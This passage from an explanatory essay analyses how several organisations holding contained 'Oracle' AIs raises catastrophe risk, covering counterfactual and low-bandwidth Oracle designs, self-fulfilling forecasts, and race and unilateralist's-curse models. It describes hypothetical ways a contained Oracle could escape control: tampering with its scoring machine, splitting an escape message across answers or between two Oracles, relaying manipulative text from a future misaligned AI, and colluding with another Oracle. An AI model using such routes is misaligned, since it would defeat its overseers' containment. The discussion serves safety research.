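Shah rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because a country can launch a missile at its enemy without being hurt by it, but a country that deploys an AI that destroys humanity also destroys itself. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to build general AI would "win the universe", he thought they would take fewer risks than might be expected for such a prize, because extinction is worse than losing. He also doubted that the prize exists, since he expected the balance of power to shift gradually, with no point at which anyone could say they had won.

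Much of his optimism depended on progress being gradual, so that AI systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and developers would learn from the small failures. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, though he had little confidence in the number. Even if progress is slow, a contained Oracle has few opportunities to fail in small ways, because it is not allowed to act. Its holders could therefore learn very little about how it would behave once free, even if they learned a great deal about its answers.

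AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, challenges the selfish reason by considering how much the risk matters to the person deciding. In one example, someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet and trying to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity, and calling it off would badly damage their career. If they would lose the whole career, calling it off would be worth it to them only if they valued humanity's future at least a hundred times as much as their career. Grace's imagined developer values it a lot, but less than ten times as much.

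A developer has even less reason to hold back if others are likely to go ahead anyway. Suppose the developer thinks it 90% likely that a rival will deploy a model with the same flaw. Cancelling the project then lowers the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the developer gives up just as much as before. Researchers have studied this pressure in more detail using formal models of AI races. Grace also points out that in many scenarios the harm would come decades after the decision, when the person who made it has already enjoyed the benefits.

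Her examples work because the risk in them is small, distant or caused by someone else. They do not explain why anyone would free an Oracle they expected to kill them within weeks. Shah's argument seems right for holders who expect that, except the desperate and those who want everyone dead. But few holders are likely to be so certain. Most would have an estimate of the risk that their own engineers disputed, and the holder with the lowest estimate would feel the least need to wait.

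Heads of AI companies have given such estimates in public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Both men lead companies that develop advanced AI despite believing it could be seriously dangerous. Grace's point about rivals suggests one possible reason, because someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may see little safety in staying out. However, Musk's and Amodei's figures describe the risk from AI as a whole, including systems that neither man controls. Someone could hold such a view and still refuse to release a particular Oracle that seemed 20% likely to kill everyone within the year.

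## How answers alone can do the harm

A holder too frightened to release its Oracle would still read the answers, since otherwise it would have no reason to keep the system. Those answers could cause a catastrophe in two ways. The Oracle might truthfully tell a malicious or careless person how to do something terrible. It might also answer a seemingly harmless request for a forecast and, by doing so, change the future it describes.

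### Honest answers to dangerous questions

Honesty makes an Oracle more useful to everyone, including people who intend harm. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine AI systems that only predict, such as a language model that predicts what text would appear under given conditions. They warn that a government could ask such a system for the weapons people would have designed in a world where a global war had prevented anyone from building AGI. The government might justify this by saying that another government would otherwise ask first. The system would need no bad goals, because it would only be describing a world in which people had already done the research.

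People can also ask dangerous questions by accident. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of the team that built the system asking, out of curiosity, about their great-grandchildren or about share prices in the year they plan to retire. Both questions concern a distant future that may contain a powerful misaligned AI. An accurate prediction of that future could include text the AI wrote to manipulate its readers.

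A holder could have staff or software refuse any question about weapons, which would stop the crudest requests. But a determined person could disguise a dangerous question or divide it into parts that each look harmless. A reader might also see a destructive use for an answer that somebody else requested for good reasons. Even accurate vetting of the questioner helps less than it seems to. Mattsson and colleagues point out that advice meant for a defender may be enough for the defender to sabotage the attacker, which would reverse their roles.

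The holder could screen answers as well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a second copy of the AI could judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm. The second copy would not change the answer, so the first could focus on accuracy. However, any answer has countless consequences, and to pick out the bad ones, the second copy would need some of the understanding of human values that Armstrong hoped the builders of an Oracle could leave out.

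Screening is easier with one holder, which can keep a single record of every question. If a customer asks about different parts of a weapon on different days, someone may notice. With five holders, the customer can ask each one about a different part, and no single record will contain all the questions. A customer refused by four holders can also try the fifth, so screening is only as strict as the most lenient holder makes it. The holders could pool their records, but each would then show its competitors what its customers and researchers were working on.

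Each new organisation that holds an Oracle adds a group of leaders who can skip their own screening and ask whatever they like, and another set of computers for spies to break into. Hubinger and colleagues stress that powerful predictive models could be dangerous even if every group that develops one uses it responsibly, because governments and terrorists have an incentive to get access. They would keep some of the models' abilities secret, since other groups are more likely to achieve something once they know it is possible.

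### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Suppose every questioner is careful and well-meaning, and asks only for forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and colleagues, 2023) describes an Oracle that investors trust. They buy if it predicts that share prices will rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast would make itself come true. Requiring accuracy therefore does not settle which forecast the Oracle gives.

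An Oracle trying to be accurate has a reason to choose the answer that makes the world easiest to predict. Hubinger and colleagues observe that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers can't always protect themselves by refusing to act on a bad forecast. An investor who hears that prices will fall does best to sell, even if every investor wants prices to rise.

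Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs that should keep an Oracle safe and useful even though answers alone can do harm. They assumed that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that its main goal is to escape, and reasoned that a design safe under those assumptions should also be safe with a weaker system.

### The counterfactual Oracle

Their counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

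1. The holder asks for the future value of some measurable quantity $F$, and the Oracle answers with a number $o$.
2. A random process decides, with a small probability, whether to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the holder switches the Oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then reads the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the hidden answer, waits for the true value and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

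As a formula, the reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the average value it really expects. A common choice is $S = -(F-o)^2$, which penalises the square of the error.

The Oracle gains nothing from an answer that persuades readers to free it, because any answer that is read scores zero. An answer is scored only when an erasure hides it from everyone, so it cannot influence $F$. The Oracle therefore does best by giving $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects $F$ to have if the answer is erased.

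Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a page that invited suggestions for questions to ask such Oracles, uses Google's share price in a month's time as an example. If the Oracle's answer is erased before anyone sees it, its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the actual price. Suppose that in this case the price is equally likely to end the month at \$180 or \$220. An answer of \$200 is wrong by \$20 either way, so its loss is 400. An answer of \$220 is right half the time and wrong by \$40 the other half, so its average loss is 800.

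If the Oracle answered \$300, excited investors might push the price up to match, but the Oracle scores nothing for being right when they read its answer. When they don't read it, the price still ends at \$180 or \$220 and the average loss from answering \$300 is 10,400, so the Oracle answers \$200 instead.

In the example, if an erasure hides the answer, the programmers must not put the question to this Oracle or any other for a month.

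The main drawback of the design is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this effect in a small experiment, training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased, each company earned a fixed profit. Otherwise, it earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the profit the Oracle had predicted. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the Oracle predicted 6 and the prediction was not erased.

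The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases, but not in the cases where people saw the prediction. It kept predicting 6 for a company that would then earn 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its predictions would have learned to predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual design gives up some accuracy so that the Oracle has no incentive to make its predictions come true.

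The design also restricts what people can ask. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if the holder tests the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise there is nothing to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the automatic scoring system be impossible to manipulate, but *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objects that this assumes away much of the difficulty. The best strategy for a very capable Oracle might be to alter the scoring machine so that it always scores the answer as correct. Nobody could catch this by reading the answer, because in an erasure nobody sees it.

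Several people who replied to Armstrong's contest page doubted that developers could reliably train an Oracle to care only about this reward. The formula describes what such an Oracle would do but doesn't explain how to train one.

### Answers that stay true after people read them

Economists get around the accuracy problem by looking for a forecast that is still right once everyone knows it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that an Oracle should do something similar, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, and a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation that won't occur.

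More than one forecast may pass this test. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. An answer of 10% would make them lose interest, while 90% would lead them to invest heavily, so either forecast would prove correct. If the Oracle can choose between them, it can determine the startup's chances of success.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the Oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, the rule starts from the chance of success if the Oracle refuses to answer, which is 40% in the example. If the Oracle announced 40%, the true chance would become about 31%. If it announced 31%, the chance would fall to about 23%, and so on down to 10%, where it would stay. The Oracle would then report "between 10% and 40%". This works if the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions that the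 single numbers in it would cause.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a related rule, under which a system may publish a price forecast only if it would still make that forecast after allowing for the market's reaction. Both proposals limit what an Oracle can achieve by choosing its words. But someone must still estimate how the world will react, and other people's Oracles may be part of that reaction.

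### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but makes the Oracle choose each one from a short list that its holder considers safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. It might still try to escape, but it would be unlikely to succeed with a one-word answer.

In the example on Armstrong's contest page, the list contains a thousand companies, and the Oracle has to name the one whose value will rise most over a week, in percentage terms. The holder then ranks the companies by how much they rose. One way to turn the rank $r$ into a reward is the formula

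$$R = \frac{|L| - r}{|L| - 1},$$

where $|L|$ is the length of the list. Naming the best company earns 1, and naming the worst earns 0. Picking one of a thousand names conveys about 10 bits of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question.

This Oracle can still make its forecast come true, because investors might buy whatever it names. In the example, the programmer therefore invests discreetly. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it. They think the worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

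The holder can also ask for judgements that have no obvious right answer. For example, it could ask which of a hundred research projects is the most promising, fund the Oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. An Oracle that can only choose from a list can't argue for its release, but it could still choose a project that served its own purposes.

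The Oracle must also maximise only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that are each harmless. Two Oracles could also split such a message between them. Suppose a holder is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The holder might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If the holder can't check the first half before running the second Oracle, each Oracle could supply half of a message that lets both escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow such combinations only if the holder can check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

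### When someone else has an Oracle too

A single holder can easily follow the ban on asking any other Oracle after an erasure, but with two holders the ban may fail even if both are careful. Suppose two banks each ask a counterfactual Oracle for Google's share price, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased. If the first bank's answer is erased, there is a 99% chance that traders at the second bank are reading their own Oracle's answer.

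The first Oracle therefore earns its reward almost entirely in months when the other one is influencing the market. If the second Oracle forecasts \$300 and its readers push the price to \$300, the first does best by forecasting close to \$300 too, and vice versa. The self-fulfilling forecast has returned even though each bank has followed the design exactly.

To fix this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose having the Oracles predict what would happen if both answers stayed hidden, written $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$. That prediction can be scored only when both banks hide their answers at the same time. A shared random process would ensure this happens, provided every bank with an Oracle used it and none asked its Oracle again in secret.

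Hubinger and colleagues are more pessimistic. Even if everyone ignores one system's output, people might read another AI's prediction of it, so the hidden answer could still affect the world. They conclude that a predictor probably has to make its predictions as if no powerful AI existed, which is an odd assumption when several organisations have one.

### Messages from a future AI

A long text has much more room for a hidden message than a share price does. Some people replying to the contest page wanted a counterfactual Oracle to predict text, such as future articles on AI safety. One participant in the discussion objected that a misaligned AI might be the author of the predicted text.

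Suppose a laboratory asks its Oracle in 2049 for the best research paper of 2051. Suppose also that, if the answer stays hidden, a misaligned AI will seize power in December 2050 and write everything published after that. An accurate Oracle would then give the laboratory one of that AI's papers in 2049. The paper might contain an attractive design for a new system. By building it, the laboratory would create the same AI more than a year early. This could happen even if the Oracle were perfectly honest and contained.

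If the Oracle's only goal is its reward, a future AI has another way to influence it. An AI that controlled the world in 2051 would also control the scoring system, so it could give full marks to whichever answer would bring it into existence sooner.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with probabilities. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to people solving the alignment problem within a year, and a 1 in 100 chance to a misaligned AI publishing a false solution that looks equally good. If someone tells the predictor that a convincing solution has appeared and asks for the text, it will rate the AI as ten times more likely than people to be the author. Even a predictor that isn't superintelligent could be dangerous, because its best guess at what a misaligned AI would write could do harm.

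There is slight evidence that language models make this kind of inference. When Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue an article about the future of AI, the continuation ended with a statement that an AI had written the piece. They caution that OpenAI's training may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI. The article was bland, so the example shows a model attributing text to an AI, but not imitating a dangerous one.

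Other organisations with an oracle make the problem worse even if they do nothing wrong. Hubinger and colleagues note that uncertainty alone about what other laboratories are doing could lead a predictor to assign a fairly high probability to a powerful AI already existing. If such an AI could fake any evidence, no choice of question could lower the probability that an AI wrote the predicted text below that level.

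Overlapping predictions could carry a message further back in time. Suppose a second laboratory asks its own Oracle in 2048 for the best paper of 2050. Even if an erasure hides that answer, the first laboratory will probably still read its Oracle's answer in 2049 and build the AI that year. The AI will then be writing papers in 2050, and the second Oracle may print one of them in 2048. If the second laboratory builds the AI at once, a third laboratory that asks in 2047 about 2049 can also receive a message. Each laboratory brings the AI forward by about a year, though none asks for a prediction more than two years ahead.

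The participant who raised this suggested, as a precaution, using only Oracles with short prediction periods and never using one during a period that another is predicting. In the example, the first laboratory would have to leave its Oracle off in 2049, because the second laboratory's Oracle is predicting 2050. The participant doubted this would work, because the whole world would have to cooperate. The rule also protects only the past, so people in 2048 would be safe only if people in 2049 obeyed it, and longer predictions would always be tempting. The participant concluded that nobody should use Oracles that can give long answers.

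### How strong is the objection?

One reply was that the attack depends on the future AI's decision theory, its rule for choosing what to do. The AI that writes the message exists in a world where an erasure hid the answer, so the message cannot help it. The message only helps an AI in a world where people read the answer, and from the first AI's point of view that world never happened.

Philosophers call this problem counterfactual mugging. Someone promises to toss a coin and pay you \$10,000 on heads if they predict that you would hand over \$100 on tails. The coin lands tails. You keep your \$100 if you consider only what your choice can still cause, but you pay if you follow the policy that would have been best before the toss. Only an AI that would pay in such cases has a reason to send messages to a world other than its own.

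This reply narrows the danger, but relying on it would be unwise. Builders who failed to give an AI the goals they wanted probably would not have controlled its decision theory either. An AI that ran the world could also write a paper with very little effort. And a misaligned AI might write manipulative papers to deceive people in 2051, even if it had no intention of influencing anyone else. An Oracle that copied such a paper could deceive its readers in 2049 just as well.

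Another participant called the conclusion too absolute, since using an Oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. This seems right if the alternative is to face the same future AI without help. But the messages would be just as dangerous, and each holder would have to judge for itself when the risk is worth taking.

The most useful suggestion was to stop using Oracles after an erasure until the period covered by the hidden prediction has ended. Suppose everyone has agreed that if an erasure hides the second laboratory's answer in 2048, all Oracles will stay off until the end of 2050. The second Oracle predicts what happens after an erasure, so it predicts a world in which the first laboratory asks nothing in 2049. This breaks the chain, because no information from 2051 can then reach 2049.

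When there is no erasure, everyone can carry on as usual, and holders could insure against the occasional pause. The participant who raised the objection called this a big improvement, though an AI that arises without help from Oracles could still send a message back by one step.

The pauses would be rare only if erasures were rare across all holders combined. Suppose each holder runs its random process once a day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an erasure, and makes predictions two years ahead. A single holder could use its Oracle for about 1,000 days on average before a 730-day pause, or 58% of the time. Five holders with separate processes would average only about 200 days before an erasure paused them all, so they could use their Oracles 22% of the time. If they shared one process, the figure would be 58% again.

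Each holder would also have to pause because of an erasure inside a rival's computers, which it could not see. The rival might hide the erasure to avoid the pause. A simpler agreement would set one date that no prediction may reach across. Messages from after that date could not reach earlier holders, who would be safe from the chain unless a misaligned AI arose before the date. But one laboratory that secretly predicted past the date could let those messages through.

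All these remedies assume that a misaligned AI would arise anyway and that the chain merely speeds it up. But two Oracles might also be able to create one together. Each could hide in its answer a design for an AI that would give the other Oracle a perfect score. If an erasure hid the first Oracle's answer, people might build the AI designed in the second Oracle's answer, and that AI would reward the first Oracle. The Oracles wouldn't need to communicate, but each would have to help the other because it expected the other to reason the same way. An Oracle that considered only the effects of its own answer would have no reason to help.

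A monopoly might not completely rule this out, because the only Oracle may not know that it is the only one and could offer the bargain to others that don't exist. No experiment has shown an Oracle doing this, and the argument requires a very capable system with an unusual decision theory. The argument is a reason for caution about the strongest Oracles, but it is much weaker evidence of danger than the case of the two banks, which requires only ordinary forecasting.

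### What a holder can secure alone

A careful laboratory can give its Oracle no reward for answers that people read, or restrict it to choosing from a short list of answers. Inspectors could check either arrangement inside the laboratory. But the laboratory cannot ensure by itself that other Oracles aren't influencing the market when its own Oracle's answer is hidden, that human beings will write the text it wants predicted, or that a customer it refuses won't get the answer elsewhere. Another organisation with an Oracle could undermine the laboratory's precautions in any of these ways without touching its computers or meaning any harm.

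For these designs, how well the holders coordinate therefore matters more than how many there are. Ten holders with one shared erasure process and one record of questions would face many of the same problems as a single holder. A single company whose departments ran Oracles with separate erasures and overlapping predictions could create the whole chain of messages by itself. Rivals have some reason to coordinate, because their forecasts become unreliable if they don't. But a holder that kept its Oracle running while everyone else paused would have the only one in use, possibly for years.

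## Why more holders and more time raise the risk

A holder might be careful enough that a catastrophe in any one month is very unlikely. These small monthly risks still add up over the years, and they add up faster when several organisations take them at once. If each holder has an independent chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a month, the chance that $n$ holders get through $T$ months without one is $(1-p)^{nT}$. The total risk is therefore

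$$P = 1-(1-p)^{nT}.$$

Here $p$ covers only catastrophes that the other holders fail to stop or repair. Nobody knows its value, and the figures below use 1% for illustration.

| | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5.9% | 21.4% | 45.3% |
| Five holders | 26.0% | 70.1% | 95.1% |

The 2018 commenter compared a lone holder that has six months with several holders that have much longer. If "several" means five and "much longer" means two years, the risk rises from 5.9% to 70.1%. Much of the increase comes from the extra time. Five holders that all gave up their Oracles after six months would run a 26.0% risk, not much more than the 21.4% for a single holder that kept its Oracle for two years.

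The result also depends heavily on $p$. With five holders over two years, the total risk is 11.3% if $p$ is 0.1% a month and 99.8% if it is 5%. The formula therefore can't show that several holders would end the world. Any constant risk approaches certainty if it lasts long enough, whether there is one holder or several. At 1% a month, a lone holder's total risk reaches 95% after about 25 years.

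### Shared flaws and falling risks

The formula assumes that the holders fail independently. But all five might buy the same containment software, with a 20% chance of a flaw that any powerful Oracle would exploit. If nothing else can go wrong, the total risk is then 20%, whether there is one holder or five. If each holder had instead written its own software, with a separate 20% chance of such a flaw, the total risk for five would be 67%.

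The case for a monopoly is weaker if all holders share the same flaw, because one holder is then as dangerous as five. A comment under *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes an arms race in which everybody dies because all the actors share a mistaken, optimistic belief about what happens when they run increasingly capable AIs. A monopolist with the same belief would make the same mistake, though perhaps later, without rivals to hurry it.

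Uncertainty about $p$ has a similar effect. Suppose the monthly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, so that it still averages 1%. The total for one holder over six months barely changes, from 5.9% to 5.7%. For five holders over two years it falls from 70% to 46%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. If those five holders went two years without a disaster, the chance that the true figure is 2% would fall from 50% to about 8%.

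Holders with near-identical Oracles may have fewer separate ways to fail, but they may also have a stronger reason to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy an AI that may be unsafe. It finds that a race to the bottom, in which firms deploy too early to get ahead of rivals, becomes more likely as their technologies become more correlated. It also finds that firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiment, which is sensible if the experiment can fail without killing those who wait.

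The formula also assumes that the monthly risk never changes, although holders might learn to run their Oracles more safely. If five holders start at 1% a month each and the risk falls smoothly, halving every year, the total is

$$1-\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1-0.01\times 2^{-t/12}\right)^{5}\approx 59\%.$$

The total risk from several holders levels off near 59%, however long they go on, because each year adds only about half as much danger as the year before. The risk from a single holder that improved at the same rate would level off at 16%. But the total levels off only if improvement outpaces the spread of the technology. If the number of holders doubled every year while the risk from each one halved, the combined monthly risk would stay constant and the total would again approach certainty.

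### The unilateralist's curse

Holders that mean well can still be dangerous together. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but their restraint did not stop Austin's rabbits from multiplying and destroying large areas of farmland.

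Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several actors can take an action alone, and each relies on its own judgement, the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. If the action is bad, a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overrates it.

In their model, each of $N$ actors wants to go ahead only if the plan's true value to everyone, $V^*$, is positive. Nobody knows $V^*$, so each actor makes an estimate with a random error. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no larger than $x$, an actor mistakes a harmful plan for a good one with probability $p = 1-F(-V^*)$. The chance that at least one of them does so is

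$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-F(-V^*)^N.$$

The earlier formula also applies to a single decision instead of many months. Bostrom and his co-authors consider a case where the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the plan's true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A lone actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

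The curse fades as the harm becomes more obvious. The figure for five actors is 11% at a true value of −2 and below 1% at −3. Releasing a misaligned superintelligence would be incomparably worse than importing rabbits, but a holder could still get the decision wrong. A holder that wrongly believes its Oracle shares human values will expect enormous benefits from releasing it, so its error in estimating the value of release can be as large as the stakes.

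Nobody in the model is selfish, and the errors do not lean towards action. The model does assume that each actor can go ahead despite the others' opposition, that the result is the same whoever acts, and that the actors judge independently. Holders of Oracles clearly can act alone, but the result may depend on who acts, because one holder's system may be better designed than another's. Their judgements would not be fully independent, since safety teams read the same papers and run many of the same tests. The more their errors coincide, the closer the risk with five holders comes to the 16% for one.

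The curse can also prevent useful plans from going ahead. If a plan needs everyone's consent, as a treaty may need every signatory to ratify it, a single actor that underrates the plan can block it. An optimistic holder could therefore do harm by releasing its own Oracle or by blocking a pause that all the others wanted.

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. The actors may still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share, for example if it includes the Oracle's design for a weapon.

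An actor can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their estimate. In the same way, an actor can ask what its plan would be worth if everybody else had judged it harmful. If the true values of plans follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its own estimate exceeds 1. In the earlier example, this cuts the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. A good plan with a true value of 1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

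*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents, however they reason. The post is right that sufficiently rational actors can avoid most of the damage, but they need to know roughly how many others could act. A laboratory may not know how many organisations have secretly built an Oracle. Bostrom and his co-authors also doubt that people can usually do the necessary calculations in practice.

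The paper's last remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but obey a group decision. That decision could come from existing laws, a majority vote or even a rule that the tallest member decides. The tallest-member rule would at least reduce the risk to that of a single actor. A majority vote reduces it much further, because with five voters a bad plan passes only if at least three make the same mistake, which happens 3% of the time in the example. Five holders that really obeyed a vote would be safer than one holder deciding alone.

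Scientists have managed something like this. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But national laws may only move the problem from organisations to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

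One objection is that conformity would have prevented much that turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the way people invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have benefited humanity on balance, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

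That record is a poor guide to releasing a powerful Oracle. A country can usually recover from a whistleblower's misjudged leak, but there is no recovery if a holder releases an AI that nobody can stop. The objection is much stronger when applied to an employee who defies management to reveal a planned release, because that employee, like Ellsberg, is acting alone to expose a danger.

### Racing to the Precipice

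Real holders also compete with each other, so each one's monthly risk may depend on how many rivals it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that prioritise speed.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a simple model of a race to build the first true AI:

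1. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a level of precautions $s$, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety.
3. The team with the highest score, $c-s$, finishes first and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI is a success with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Skill matters more when $\mu$ is larger. If $\mu$ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions, but if $\mu$ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway.

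Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. In the easiest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers $s$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

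$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

The risk of disaster is therefore $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by being careless but gains just as much as before by cutting corners.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. It sets its precautions at $s=\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. A close rival can therefore make it abandon nearly all its precautions. At the highest enmity, $e=1$, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

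| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=1$ | Five teams, $\mu=1$ | Two teams, $\mu=4$ | Five teams, $\mu=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With $\mu=1$ and no information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. The paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

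They were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once teams know their own capabilities, publishing everyone's can lower or raise the risk. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu=1$, the risk for two teams is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

Extra teams sometimes add little risk or even reduce it. If $\mu$ is close to zero, two teams already take almost no precautions, so more teams can add little risk. At $\mu=0.1$, with full enmity and no information, the risk is 95% with two teams and 98% with five. If skill matters enough, no team skimps on precautions until the race becomes crowded. At $\mu=4$, the risk is zero with up to four teams, and a fifth raises it to 20%.

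Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu=5$, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. But extra teams reduce the risk only once $\mu$ reaches about 3.8, when the risk has already fallen to about 5%. Below that, where the risk is highest, more teams still increase it.

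Oracle holders have already built their AI, so the model applies to them only if they are racing towards something else, such as releasing the Oracle or using its designs to build a stronger system. The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins, after which nobody else can cause a disaster. With Oracles, one holder's success would not necessarily stop the other four from trying. The model therefore accounts for the pressure to be careless but omits the risk that builds up over time.

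### What later models change

In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also covers races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. If luck plays a large part in AI development, the 2013 figures are therefore probably too high. The article also finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close, so secrecy is not a reliable safeguard.

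A rival that is far behind may add little danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. On this view, a holder with a much weaker Oracle should count as less than one holder in the formula.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, if the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

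They also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out still suffers from a competitor's catastrophe, which resembles Grace's point about rivals. In the same situation, each of five Oracle holders could sincerely wish that nobody had an Oracle and still hurry to use its own.

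In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a model to separate the effect of racing from the effect of having more chances to fail. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so if there are four labs, each contributes a quarter of it. In this model, additional labs can therefore raise the risk only by making everyone go faster.

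They do so for two reasons. Each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, and each has more rivals from which it might win the market. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total danger before a racing lab would accept it. The answer is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A single authority setting one pace for all the labs would accept the delay for a reduction of only $r$.

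| Racing labs | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

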